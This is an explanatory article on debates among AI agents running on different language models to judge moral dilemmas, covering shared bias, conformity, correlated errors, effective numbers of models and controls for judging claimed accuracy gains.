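# Using different AI models in simulated moral debate

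## What a mixed-model moral debate is and what it is meant to correct

In a simulated moral debate, several AI agents discuss a moral question, for example about a family quarrel, a medical choice or a public policy, and return a verdict. Each agent is a program that runs on a large language model, its underlying model, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. Researchers often call this the "base model", but that phrase can also mean a pretrained-only model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained further to follow instructions or suit human preferences.

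In a same-model debate, every agent runs on the same underlying model, so the agents share any bias in moral judgment that the model learned in training. If the model tends to side with whoever tells the story, five copies of it will tend to do so too, and their unanimous verdict is worth little more than the verdict of one. A mixed-model debate is meant to correct this shared-model bias. Its agents run on two or more underlying models, usually from different companies, in the hope that the models are biased in different directions.

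Most research on debate among language models concerns questions that have a correct answer. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies and found that most dealt with general knowledge, mathematics or formal reasoning, where a benchmark supplies the answer. Moral questions rarely have a benchmark of this kind, so when agents agree on who wronged whom, a researcher usually can't check their answer as they would check a sum. The agreement may rest on good arguments or on a habit that all the agents had before the debate.

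### A debate from dilemma to verdict

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) took 1,000 dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose the posts on which commenters disagreed most. Each agent had to give one of five verdicts and explain it in at most two paragraphs. The verdicts were that the writer is at fault, the other party is at fault, both are, neither is, or the post gives too little information. The instructions prioritized the correct verdict over agreement and allowed agents to change their minds, but not merely to reach consensus. A debate ended when all agents agreed, or after four rounds.

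In one of these debates, a 28-year-old British man had saved money for himself and his girlfriend to move house, and he did not want to spend it on a trip to Disneyland in Florida. His girlfriend, who had been there twice, called the trip a dealbreaker. Three agents, running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, judged the case in turn. Gemini answered first and blamed the girlfriend for her ultimatum. Claude, which could see Gemini's answer, found neither of them at fault because they wanted different things. GPT-4.1 answered last and wrote that it agreed with Claude.

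In the second round, all three models repeated their verdicts. In the third, Gemini switched to "both at fault", on the grounds that the man could have looked for a compromise, while the other two kept theirs. In the fourth, Gemini switched to "neither at fault", and the debate ended with a unanimous verdict.

No new fact about the couple had entered the discussion. On the way to the majority's verdict Gemini had passed through one that no agent had held before, and which blamed a man it had twice cleared. It may have responded to the reasons or to the count of two against one, and the transcript cannot settle which. Sachdeva and van Nuenen therefore looked for patterns over thousands of debates and measured two tendencies. Inertia is an agent's tendency to repeat its own earlier verdict, and conformity its tendency to adopt the verdicts of others. Their statistical model gives each possible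 verdict *v* a score, and a higher score means a higher probability that the agent will choose it:

$$\text{score}(v)=\theta_{mv}+\phi_{dv}+\alpha_m\,\mathbf{1}[v=v_{m,r-1}]+\gamma_{\text{prev},m}\,n^{\text{prev}}_v+\gamma_{\text{within},m}\,n^{\text{within}}_v$$

Here θ is model *m*'s general preference for the verdict, and φ is how strongly dilemma *d* favours it. The inertia term α applies only if the model gave the same verdict in the previous round. The two γ terms measure conformity by adding a fixed amount for each time the verdict appeared in earlier rounds or earlier in the current round.

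The Disneyland agents spoke in sequence, so only Gemini's opening verdict was independent. In the other common arrangement, all agents answer each round simultaneously and see one another's answers only afterwards. The first round of a simultaneous debate therefore provides an independent vote, which combines the verdicts that agents give before seeing any others.

Designers also differ in how they end a debate. Among the 97 designs for which Motger and colleagues could identify a formal rule, 46.4% used a majority vote and 20.6% required the agents to converge on one answer. Many designs leave the final decision to a judge, a separate agent that reads the transcript or a summary of it.

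### Changing the model and changing the instructions

The notation of Yang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling*, shows exactly what mixing alters. Let *q* be the question, $I_j$ the instruction to agent *j*, and $O_{t-1}$ the collected answers of the previous round. In a same-model debate the answer of agent *j* in round *t* is

$$o_{j,1}=p(q,I_j),\qquad o_{j,t}=p(q,I_j,O_{t-1})\ \text{ from round 2 on,}$$

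where *p* is the one model behind every agent. In a mixed-model debate $p_{k_j}$ takes the place of *p*: agent *j* runs on model number $k_j$ from a pool $p_1,\dots,p_K$. The roster is the list of these models with the number of seats each one holds. Two GPT seats, two Claude seats and a Gemini seat make a different roster from one with four GPT seats and a Gemini seat, and the two may well return different verdicts. (Where agents speak in turn, the answers already given in the current round join the input.)

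A persona is a role, viewpoint or moral theory that the designer writes into $I_j$. It does not change *p*. A debate in which one model plays several sharply different personas is still a same-model debate, because its agents share the same training, although Yang and colleagues also count it as heterogeneous.

Debate designs more often give agents different personas than different underlying models. Of the 151 designs in the survey by Motger and colleagues, 53.6% varied the personas and 27.8% varied the models. Same-model debate was the most common setup, at 81.5%, which overlaps with the 27.8% because some studies tried both kinds. GPT models appeared in 78.1% of the designs. The survey was published in July 2026, but its literature search ended in July 2025, so newer practice may differ.

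Whether a persona can supply real disagreement depends on how much it changes the model's answers. Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, tested this with seven models from 2024 or earlier, made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They generated three sets of 200 fictional people with random combinations of age, sex, income, education, occupation, religion and country. Each model took the role of each person and answered two standard questionnaires on morals and values, using a six-point scale. On average, about 60% of the answers fell on a single option.

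For the moral questionnaire, Lee and colleagues computed the index $1-H/\log_2 6$, where *H* is the entropy of the answers, a measure of how widely they scatter. The index is 0 if the answers spread evenly over the six options and 1 if they are all the same. The researchers also used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far the personas shifted the answers from those the model gave without a persona.

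| Moral dimension | Concentration of answers (0 to 1) | Shift caused by personas | Answers within the top two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.50 | 0.29 | 90.6% |
| Harm | 0.46 | 0.29 | 88.5% |
| Loyalty to one's group | 0.20 | 0.47 | 68.1% |
| Authority | 0.19 | 0.48 | 66.0% |
| Purity | 0.17 | 0.43 | 61.9% |

The personas did have an effect, and it was large for some values. In a further test on three models, the average score for tradition was 2.48 for personas without a religion and 4.32 for Orthodox ones, although Lee and colleagues suspect that stereotypes explain part of the difference. Scores for harm and fairness varied much less. Many moral dilemmas depend on harm and fairness, so a panel of personas may look varied and still weigh the central issue in the same way.

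Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Average answers correlated at about 0.99 across the three sets of personas, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that the bias lies in the models. But three large random samples from the same pool of attributes would give similar averages even if every persona changed the answer. Answers that cluster together don't prove bias either, since most people would also agree that hurting a defenceless animal is wrong. The models also answered single questions from short demographic sketches, which probably steer a model far less than an instruction to argue as a Kantian or to defend the accused.

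Agents instructed to start from different positions may still converge during a debate. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) assigned each agent an opening answer of yes or no and part of the facts, then had the agents debate for three rounds. The material included 710 moral cases on which human judges had disagreed. In same-model debates on GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5, the agents' stances converged and still leaned towards the underlying model's default.

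### Two causes of artificial consensus

Artificial consensus is agreement that comes from shared training or from the debate process, not from the merits of the arguments. *Preserving Disagreement* (Sela, 2026) separates these two causes. Agents built on the same model share training data, learned preferences and patterns of reasoning, so they tend toward the same verdict before the debate begins. Agents may also start with different views and lose them during discussion, as those in the minority adopt whatever position sounds most compelling. Sela calls this debate capture.

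Mixing models directly reduces how much training the agents share, and in Sela's own policy simulation, agents on different small models clustered less on one option. How much mixing helps depends on whether the models lean in different directions, because a bias they all share remains in any mixture of them. The seven models in the persona study came from three companies, yet all were firmest on harm and fairness. Three such models may be worth less than three independent opinions. The effective number of models is the number of fully independent models that would be worth as much as the actual group.

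Debate capture is harder to remove by mixing models. In the formula for debate, a different $p_{k_j}$ may give each agent a different first verdict, but from the second round on, every agent's input includes $O_{t-1}$. Sachdeva and van Nuenen observed the effect of this with two models from different companies, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. When the models answered without seeing each other's verdicts, they agreed in the first round on 66.1% of the dilemmas. When GPT-4.1 could see Claude's verdict before answering, nearly 90% of debates ended in the first round, compared with only about 40% on the same dilemmas when Claude could see GPT-4.1's verdict first. Both models are now old, but the tendency persists. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), a simulation study, reports stricter majority-following and lower stubbornness in the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol.

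The rules of a debate can produce agreement on a larger scale. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), agents representing different stakeholders debated ethical dilemmas under four designs. With three rounds of plain debate and a fixed list of possible actions, 6% of debates reached full consensus. When the procedure merged the agents' demands into one proposal and forced each agent to accept or reject it, 95.1% did. This agreement was at least partly real, since the merged proposal met nearly every change the agents had asked for, and people reach compromises in much the same way. But a reader who saw only the second figure would greatly overestimate how much the agents agreed to begin with.

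Using different models also does not guarantee that the verdict will fall between their opening views. Classical models of opinion treat discussion as repeated averaging, so a group can never finish outside the range in which it started. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that some AI model families do finish outside it. Discussion can also reduce the material on which agents agree. In Wan and colleagues' moral cases, when every agent read every other agent's output, the score for retaining critical facts fell over three rounds from 1.00 to 0.47 with GPT-4.1 and to 0.78 with Qwen 3.5.

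### What a designer can vary, and for what purpose

The models in a debate can differ by developer, language and training method. Developers make different decisions about what an assistant should say. Models trained mainly on text in different languages may have learned different moral conventions. A designer can also combine ordinary instruction-following models with models built for step-by-step reasoning, or with a model that has only been pretrained. These differences tend to occur together. Sela used seven models from five organisations, including a coding model, a reasoning model and an "uncensored" one, so it is hard to tell which difference produced an effect.

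People also mix models for different reasons. One is to get a more accurate verdict, which has to be measured against a standard outside the debate. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) found that discussion among different models reduced the error of numerical estimates in all four domains tested, while discussion among three copies of one model did no better than pooling that model's independent answers. Moral verdicts are usually measured against human opinion instead, which is a poor standard for the cases that most need debate, because people disagree about them.

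Mixing models is also meant to widen the spread of views, an aim that doesn't require a correct answer. Wan and colleagues measure this spread by stance entropy, $H=-\sum p\log p$, where *p* is the share of agents holding each stance. With logarithms to base 2, four agents split evenly between yes and no score 1, a three-to-one split scores 0.81, and unanimity scores 0. Agents that answered at random would also score high, so the score means little until someone reads their reasons.

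The remaining aim is to depend less on one company's values, which neither accuracy nor entropy measures. A direct test is to replace that company's models, rerun the debates and count the verdicts that change. If models from three companies independently give the same verdict, the majority verdict would stay the same if any one of them were replaced, even though there is no spread of views and all three may be wrong. A debate among models from three companies can still fail the test if one model holds its position in every debate and the other two conform.

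## How much bias a mixture can cancel when the models are correlated

Suppose that each agent rates how wrong an action was, from 1 for harmless to 7 for very wrong, and that the designer averages the ratings before any discussion. The rating that model *i* gives in case *j* is a sum of four parts:

$$y_{ij}=t_j+c+d_i+e_{ij}$$

The target $t_j$ is the rating that the case deserves. The common bias *c* affects every model in the roster, while the model-specific bias $d_i$ makes some models harsher than the rest and others more lenient. The noise $e_{ij}$ changes each time the same model answers. With one seat for each of *n* models, the average rating is

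$$\bar y_j=t_j+c+\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_{ij}$$

In the two sums, positive and negative terms partly cancel. The common bias comes through at full size, because the average of five identical numbers is that number. If the model-specific biases and the noise are independent, average zero and have standard deviations $\sigma_d$ and $\sigma_e$, the typical (root-mean-square) error is

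$$\sqrt{c^2+\frac{\sigma_d^2+\sigma_e^2}{n}}$$

If models share a common bias of 1.2 points and their model-specific biases have a standard deviation of 0.6, then, ignoring noise, a single model has a typical error of √(1.44 + 0.36) = 1.34. Averaging five different models reduces this to √(1.44 + 0.072) = 1.23, and adding more models cannot bring it below 1.2. The mean of five agents running on the same model still has a typical error of 1.34, because all five have the same model-specific bias $d_i$.

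Mixing removes 8% of the error. If the common bias is instead 0.6 and the model-specific biases have a standard deviation of 1.2, a single model is still off by 1.34, but the mean of five is off by only 0.80. The error of a single model therefore doesn't predict how much mixing will help.

Real models can have biases that are nearly all in the same direction. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 small, publicly downloadable models 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities, and collected 2.51 million answers. Each model guessed too high on average, although for five the excess was within the margin of error. Pooling all 15 left the bias as large as the average model's, whereas independent biases would have shrunk by a factor of almost four.

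### The effective number of models

A bias can vary from case to case. Several models may be too harsh about lying and too lenient about neglect, so their errors rise and fall together. The correlation *r* measures how closely the errors are related, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall in exact proportion.

Let each of *n* models have error variance $\sigma^2$, and let every pair have correlation *r*. The variance of their mean error combines *n* variances with *n*(*n* − 1) covariances:

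$$\frac{n\sigma^2+n(n-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(n-1)r]$$

The mean of *k* fully independent models would have variance $\sigma^2/k$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of models:

$$k=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

| Average correlation | Five models are worth | Twenty models are worth | Upper limit (1/*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
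| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

At a correlation of 0.6, fifteen extra models add almost nothing. Replacing some of the five with less correlated models would do more.

The effective number does not reflect bias that is the same in every case, because a correlation is computed after subtracting each model's average error. If five models rate every action 1.2 points too high and otherwise err independently, their correlation is 0 and the effective number is five, despite the shared bias. If the shared bias instead varies by case, with a typical size of 1.2, and is as often too harsh as too lenient, it does raise the correlation. When the model-specific part also varies by case, the correlation is 1.44/(1.44 + 0.36) = 0.8. Five models are then worth 1.2, and their mean again has a typical error of 1.23. A designer needs both the average error and the correlation to detect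 both kinds of bias.

Choosing models from different providers lowers the correlation only a little. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine providers, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mix of general questions, errors correlated at 0.53 between models from the same provider and 0.46 between models from different providers. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. By the formula, five models from different providers are equivalent to 1.8 independent models on the first test and 2.0 on the second, compared with 1.6 and 1.9 for five from the same provider.

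*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a similar result for nine models from seven families, which judged how one sentence related to another. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation (0.60). Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

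### Condorcet's theorem and what dependence does to it

Verdicts such as "at fault" and "not at fault" have no average, so designers usually count votes. The argument for doing so goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that each of *n* voters, an odd number, has the same probability *p* of choosing the right one. If they vote independently, the majority is right with probability

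$$P=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

If each voter's chance of being right, *p*, is above one half, the majority's chance of being right, *P*, approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. With five voters who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, and adding more voters lowers that figure further.

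Voters can make the same mistakes without influencing one another. For example, three quarters of the cases might be ordinary, with each voter getting 90% of them right. The other quarter might contain a misleading detail, with each voter getting only 10% of those right. Each voter is then right 70% of the time overall, but the majority of five voters is right in only about 75% of cases. A thousand voters would do hardly any better, because the majority would still almost always be wrong in the cases with the misleading detail.

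A better voting rule can't remove this limit in general. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that when every pair of models has the same positive correlation, even the best way of combining their answers leaves some error, however many models are added. The number of votes to require is a separate choice, and *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that dependence can change the best threshold when, for instance, a false accusation does more harm than a missed offence.

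Giving one model different instructions makes its errors somewhat independent, but much less so than the theorem requires. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) classified speakers in city council recordings with three methods that used the same model but gave it different examples or context. The methods were right 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of the time. Their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, compared with the 94.3% expected if their errors had been independent.

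Copying is another source of dependence. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) connects the usual correlation measures to an older model in which voters follow an opinion leader. In a simple version, each voter copies the leader with probability one half and otherwise votes independently, with the same accuracy as the leader. Any two voters both copy the leader in a quarter of cases, so their votes have a correlation of 0.25. The first speaker in a sequential debate can become such a leader, as Claude did when GPT-4.1 saw Claude's verdicts before giving its own.

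The reliability of a majority verdict depends on the vote count. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is eight to six, the same as when it is two to none. Correlation between models makes even a unanimous vote less reliable. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent voters of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

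### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison of this kind, covering more than 350 models. It uses recorded answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one run by the platform Hugging Face and the other, Helm, by Stanford University. For each pair of models, it measures how often they chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong. Using only those questions prevents two good models from looking alike merely because both know the answer.

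| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both were wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected from random choice among wrong options | 12.7% | 33.3% |

More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for shared developers and, on Hugging Face, for shared architecture and size. On Helm, a shared developer added 2.2 percentage points to this agreement, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy added about 5.5. On Hugging Face, where many entries are modified versions of the same open model, a shared architecture added 7.6 points and a shared developer 6.6, both more than accuracy did.

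These percentages are not correlations, so they can't replace *r* in the formula. They also don't show that the models acquired the same bias in training, since a question may have one wrong option that would tempt almost anyone. The pattern also appeared in a newer test on another subject. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

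Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a similarity measure that uses all the questions and corrects for accuracy. They named it chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that two models pick the same option if each picks according to the probabilities it assigns. The expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is what two independent models of the same quality would reach. If the models assign the correct option average probabilities $a_1$ and $a_2$, and each question has *K* options, then

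$$c_{\text{exp}}=a_1a_2+\frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{K-1}$$

A CAPA score of 0 means the models are no more alike than independent ones, and 1 is the maximum. Suppose two models agree on 76% of four-option questions. If both give the correct answer an average probability of 0.8, independent models would agree on 65%, and CAPA is 0.31. If that average is only 0.5, independent models would agree on 33%, and CAPA is 0.64. The same raw agreement indicates much more shared error in the second case.

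Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both tests, and question difficulty explained little of the rise. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, the kind most debates use.

The researchers also asked nine models to mark other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the model being marked. A model that judges a debate may therefore favour debaters that resemble it, even if other companies made all of them.

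Pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the models in a roster fail together. Three models might each be wrong on half of the questions, with no correlation between any two of them, yet all three could fail together on a quarter of the questions or on none. In Chen's larger test, 67 models all failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while a statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

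### When discussion strengthens a shared error

Everything so far concerns independent votes. For debates, Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate*, worked out in 2024 what follows if an agent treats the other agents' answers as evidence. In their theory, an agent infers a hidden concept θ that could explain both the question and the answers to it, then replies according to that concept. In a moral debate the candidates might be "this is a broken promise" and "this is a reasonable change of mind". With question *x*, previous answers $z_1,\dots,z_n$ and model parameters $\phi_i$, the weight of a concept is

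$$w(\theta)\propto P(\theta\mid\phi_i)\,P(x\mid\theta,\phi_i)\prod_{j=1}^{n}P(z_j\mid\theta,\phi_i)$$

The question contributes one factor to this product, and each answer contributes another. Suppose the agent starts with no preference between the two concepts, the question favours "change of mind" by 50 to 1, and each earlier answer is twice as probable under "broken promise". Three such answers favour "broken promise" by 8 to 1, so the agent still favours "change of mind". Ten answers favour "broken promise" by 1,024 to 1, so the agent now favours it by about 20 to 1. If the ten answers came from copies of one model, they contain little more information than one answer, but the product counts each as independent evidence.

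Estornell and Liu used this formula to show that if all agents have identical parameters, the probability that another round leaves the leading concept unchanged approaches 1 as agents are added. They also showed that if many answers point to the same concept, that concept comes to determine the next reply, whichever models wrote those answers. Using different models avoids the first condition, but it avoids the second only if the models actually answer differently.

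The last result is that expected accuracy at the end of the debate falls as more agents share the same misconception. A model has a misconception if it treats a false concept as a better explanation than the true one for more than half of the questions that the true concept generates. Estornell and Liu doubt that adding models would help, because the models' training data overlap so heavily, but this is a judgment about current models and not part of the proof.

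The theory depends on the strong assumption that once an agent has settled on a concept, neither the question nor the other answers influence its reply any further. An agent that repeats a colleague's phrase, or changes its verdict because of one detail in an argument, violates this assumption. The first two results also describe what happens as the number of agents or similar answers grows without limit, but the Disneyland debate had three agents.

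In Fortuna and Bertalanič's same-model teams of five, three rounds of debate reduced the spread of the estimates by 93%, but the variance of the error a model repeats each time it answers the same question fell by only 0.9%. In a second experiment, agents that revised alone, seeing only their own previous answer, improved about as much as those that debated, and their estimates spread further apart. Reading one another's answers made the agents agree but did not visibly improve their accuracy. Fortuna and Bertalanič also ran mixed-model debates but drew no conclusion from them, because a software fault showed agents wrong numbers in about a third of those teams.

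### When the right answer is in dispute

A researcher can measure *c* on a Fermi problem because the problem has a known answer. In a moral case, the researcher can measure only the differences between models and the sum of the target and the common bias. Suppose five models rate a lie told to spare someone's feelings at 5.2 on average. A person who thinks the lie deserves a 4 will find the models 1.2 points too harsh, and a strict Kantian who would give it 6.5 will find them 1.3 points too lenient. More ratings from the same models can't settle which person is right.

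CAPA has the same problem. Observed agreement can be measured without an answer key, but expected agreement depends on how often the models are right. If two models agree on 76% of moral cases with four possible verdicts, their CAPA score is 0.31 if we assume they are usually right and 0.64 if we assume they are right half the time. A critic who distrusts both models will therefore find more shared bias in the same verdicts.

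Researchers often measure models' errors against human judgments, which can make the errors correlate even when the models share nothing. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, then subtracted a human rating, which they acknowledge is subjective, from each model's rating. The differences correlated at about 0.65 between models. If two models and the human all gave unrelated random scores with the same spread, the differences would still correlate at 0.5, because both contain the same human score. Some of the 0.65 may therefore come from the human ratings.

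Treating a human majority's answer as correct raises a similar problem. Kohli defined the right answer as the one most of 100 people had chosen, and acknowledges that on contested items this may be a preference rather than a correct answer. By this standard, ten simulated human votes, drawn at random from those people's answers, were equivalent to only 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. The simulated voters didn't influence each other, but their votes were correlated because more people disagreed with the majority on some items than on others. A low effective number of votes on disputed moral cases may therefore reflect human disagreement about those cases as well as shared bias.

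Unanimous disagreement with the target can mean that the target is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined seven multiple-choice questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same option and were marked wrong. In six of them, the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. If every model rejects a moral verdict that most people support, the models may share a bias, or their answers may reflect something that most people overlook.

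A designer can detect some shared biases without an agreed correct verdict. One way is to present the Disneyland story twice with the same facts, narrated once by the man and once by his girlfriend. A model that puts all the blame on her in the first version and all of it on him in the second has made at least one mistake, whoever was at fault. If every model does this, they all favour the narrator, and mixing them will not remove that bias. The test cannot detect a bias that affects both versions equally, such as being too harsh on anyone who issues an ultimatum.

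## Which comparison shows that mixing improved accuracy

Suppose that three models answer the same questions and are right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time. If they err independently, at least two of them are right with probability

$$p_1p_2+p_1p_3+p_2p_3-2p_1p_2p_3=0.63+0.54+0.42-0.756=0.834$$

Their majority vote is therefore right 83% of the time. The average member is right 73% of the time, so a researcher could truthfully report that mixing raised accuracy by ten points. But the best of the three models is right 90% of the time on its own.

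If the three models then discuss each question and their final vote is right 86% of the time, discussion has made the vote almost three points more accurate, but the best model is still more accurate. A claim that the mixed debate "improved accuracy" means little unless we know what the researcher compared it with.

### Four controls

| Compare the mixed debate with | If the mixed debate wins, the gain did not come merely from |
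|---|---|
| The best single model on the roster | adding a strong model to weaker ones |
| A same-model debate for every model on the roster | letting agents debate, whichever model they run on |
| An independent vote by the same roster | counting the answers of several models |
| Each of these at equal computing cost | producing more answers or more text |

The best single model should be chosen by its score on a separate set of questions. Part of the top scorer's lead on the test itself is probably luck, which would make the comparison unfair to the mixture. The comparison should also include debates among copies of each model, because a mixed debate can easily beat a debate among copies of its weakest member.

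The independent vote must give each model the same share of the answers as it has in the debate, so that the comparison separates the benefit of having different models from the benefit of letting them talk. To equalize the computation, a researcher can match the number of answers. Three agents that debate for three rounds produce nine answers, so the vote should also have nine, three from each model. The debate still uses more computation because its agents must read one another's answers.

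A designer who only wants the most accurate verdict can compare the mixed-model debate with the best single model and consider the cost. Testing whether different models improve each other's answers also requires a comparison with their independent vote.

### Gains over the average of two models

Designers have mixed models in debates since at least 2023, when ReConcile had different models discuss a question and weighted their votes by confidence. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025; originally titled *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*) tested five debate designs with four models on nine benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. When all the debaters used the same model, each design beat a single agent reasoning step by step in at most 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

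The researchers then tried a simple change called Heter-MAD. Each time an agent has to write something, the program picks a model at random from a pool. In their test, it picked GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B with equal probability, so an agent could run on GPT in one round and Llama in the next. With three agents, a single model writes all the opening answers in a quarter of debates (2 × ½³). Heter-MAD's results are therefore averages over many combinations of models, including some that use only one model in the first round.

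The table shows average accuracy over the nine benchmarks, in percent, for the four designs that Zhang and colleagues mixed.

| Debate design | GPT-4o-mini only | Llama 3.1 70B only | Mixed | Mixed minus average of the two | Mixed minus the better one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society of Minds | 74.3 | 69.9 | 76.7 | +4.6 | +2.4 |
| Exchange of Thoughts | 73.4 | 66.5 | 75.7 | +5.8 | +2.3 |
| ChatEval | 74.8 | 69.6 | 75.1 | +2.9 | +0.3 |
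| AgentVerse | 75.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 | +2.0 | −1.7 |

The gains of 2.7% to 8.2% that Zhang and colleagues report are relative changes from the average of the two same-model debates. The mixed debate scored at most 2.4 points higher than the better same-model debate, and with AgentVerse it scored 1.7 points lower. GPT-4o-mini alone, answering once after step-by-step reasoning, averaged 77.0%, slightly more than the best mixed debate in the table.

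The comparison is fairer when the debaters also reason step by step. Under that condition, the mixed Society of Minds debate averaged 82.1% on the seven benchmarks outside programming. GPT-4o-mini, the stronger model, averaged 80.5% when debating with itself and 80.4% when a majority vote was taken among its repeated answers. The 1.7-point gain over the majority vote is the best result for mixing in the study.

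This comparison still doesn't show that discussion helped, because Zhang and colleagues did not include an independent vote by the two models. They sorted the questions by which model's own debate had solved them. The mixture gained mostly on questions that only one of the two had solved, and it rarely solved questions that neither had solved. Two models that combined their answers without discussion could show the same pattern.

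### Mixtures between the worst and the best model

*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares mixed debates with both the worst and the best same-model debate. The three agents ran on models from a pool of small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training). The researchers tested an ordinary discussion, a design in which each agent follows a different method of reasoning, and an adversarial design in which one agent has to contradict the other. The figures are average accuracies in percent over three benchmarks of each kind.

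| Benchmarks | Debate design | Worst same-model debate | Mixed debate | Best same-model debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Ordinary discussion | 63.6 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| Text | Different methods | 54.1 | 66.3 | 67.0 |
| Text | Adversarial | 45.9 | 62.4 | 66.2 |
| Images and text | Ordinary discussion | 29.3 | 61.9 | 62.6 |
| Images and text | Different methods | 26.3 | 58.3 | 63.2 |
| Images and text | Adversarial | 27.3 | 49.6 | 46.0 |

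The mixture beat the best same-model debate once, matched it once and did worse four times. The gap may be wider than the table shows, because in the study's main results InternLM3-8B, a model of the same size, averaged 70.6% with different methods on the same three text benchmarks.

In every row, though, the mixture came much closer to the best model than to the worst. Mixing would usually not help a designer who already knows which model is best, but a designer who has to guess could use it to avoid the risk of filling every seat with the worst model, while scoring a few points below the best.

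### When the same roster votes without discussion

In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (September 2026), Ferreira, Liu and Zheng included the independent vote that the other two studies lack. They formed 80 teams of three different models from a pool of 19 and gave each team 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, covering arithmetic, school mathematics, academic subjects and common sense. Each team debated for three rounds. For the vote, the same three models then each gave three independent answers to each question, and the majority of the nine answers became the team's answer.

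Debates averaged 88.4% accuracy and votes 89.4%. The difference was 1.04 points (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 1.61), and it was 0.93 points when the researchers repeated the test on other questions. Debate scored higher in only 83 of the 320 pairings of a team with a benchmark, but many pairings were tied, so the median difference was zero. Teams with four models in five seats did about as well in debate as in a vote. Debate was clearly better only on the academic questions, by 2.8 points, when the weakest of the four models held two of the five seats.

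In a smaller test, Ferreira and colleagues followed ten mixed teams round by round. Accuracy rose from 84.6% in the opening vote to 87.2% in the second round, a gain of 2.6 points, and then stayed flat. But a debate has produced more answers by the end than at the opening vote, and the 80 larger comparisons suggest that the same number of independent answers would have improved accuracy at least as much.

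Mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% in same-model debates, so the extra diversity had some effect on the discussion. However, debating took more computation than voting. In the same-model tests, a debate produced about as much text as the equivalent vote but processed 3.4 times as many tokens, the units in which models read and write, because every agent reread the others' answers.

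On knowledge questions, debate within weak and middling teams beat the best member's single answer by at least ten points in 19 cases. The average gain in those cases was 13.5 points with debate and 16.4 with a vote without discussion. However, this compares nine answers with one. Across all 23 models in the study, taking the majority of nine answers from the same model raised accuracy by 6.9 points on academic questions and 8.0 on common sense. Roughly half of the advantage over the best member could therefore come from asking more often, without any mixing.

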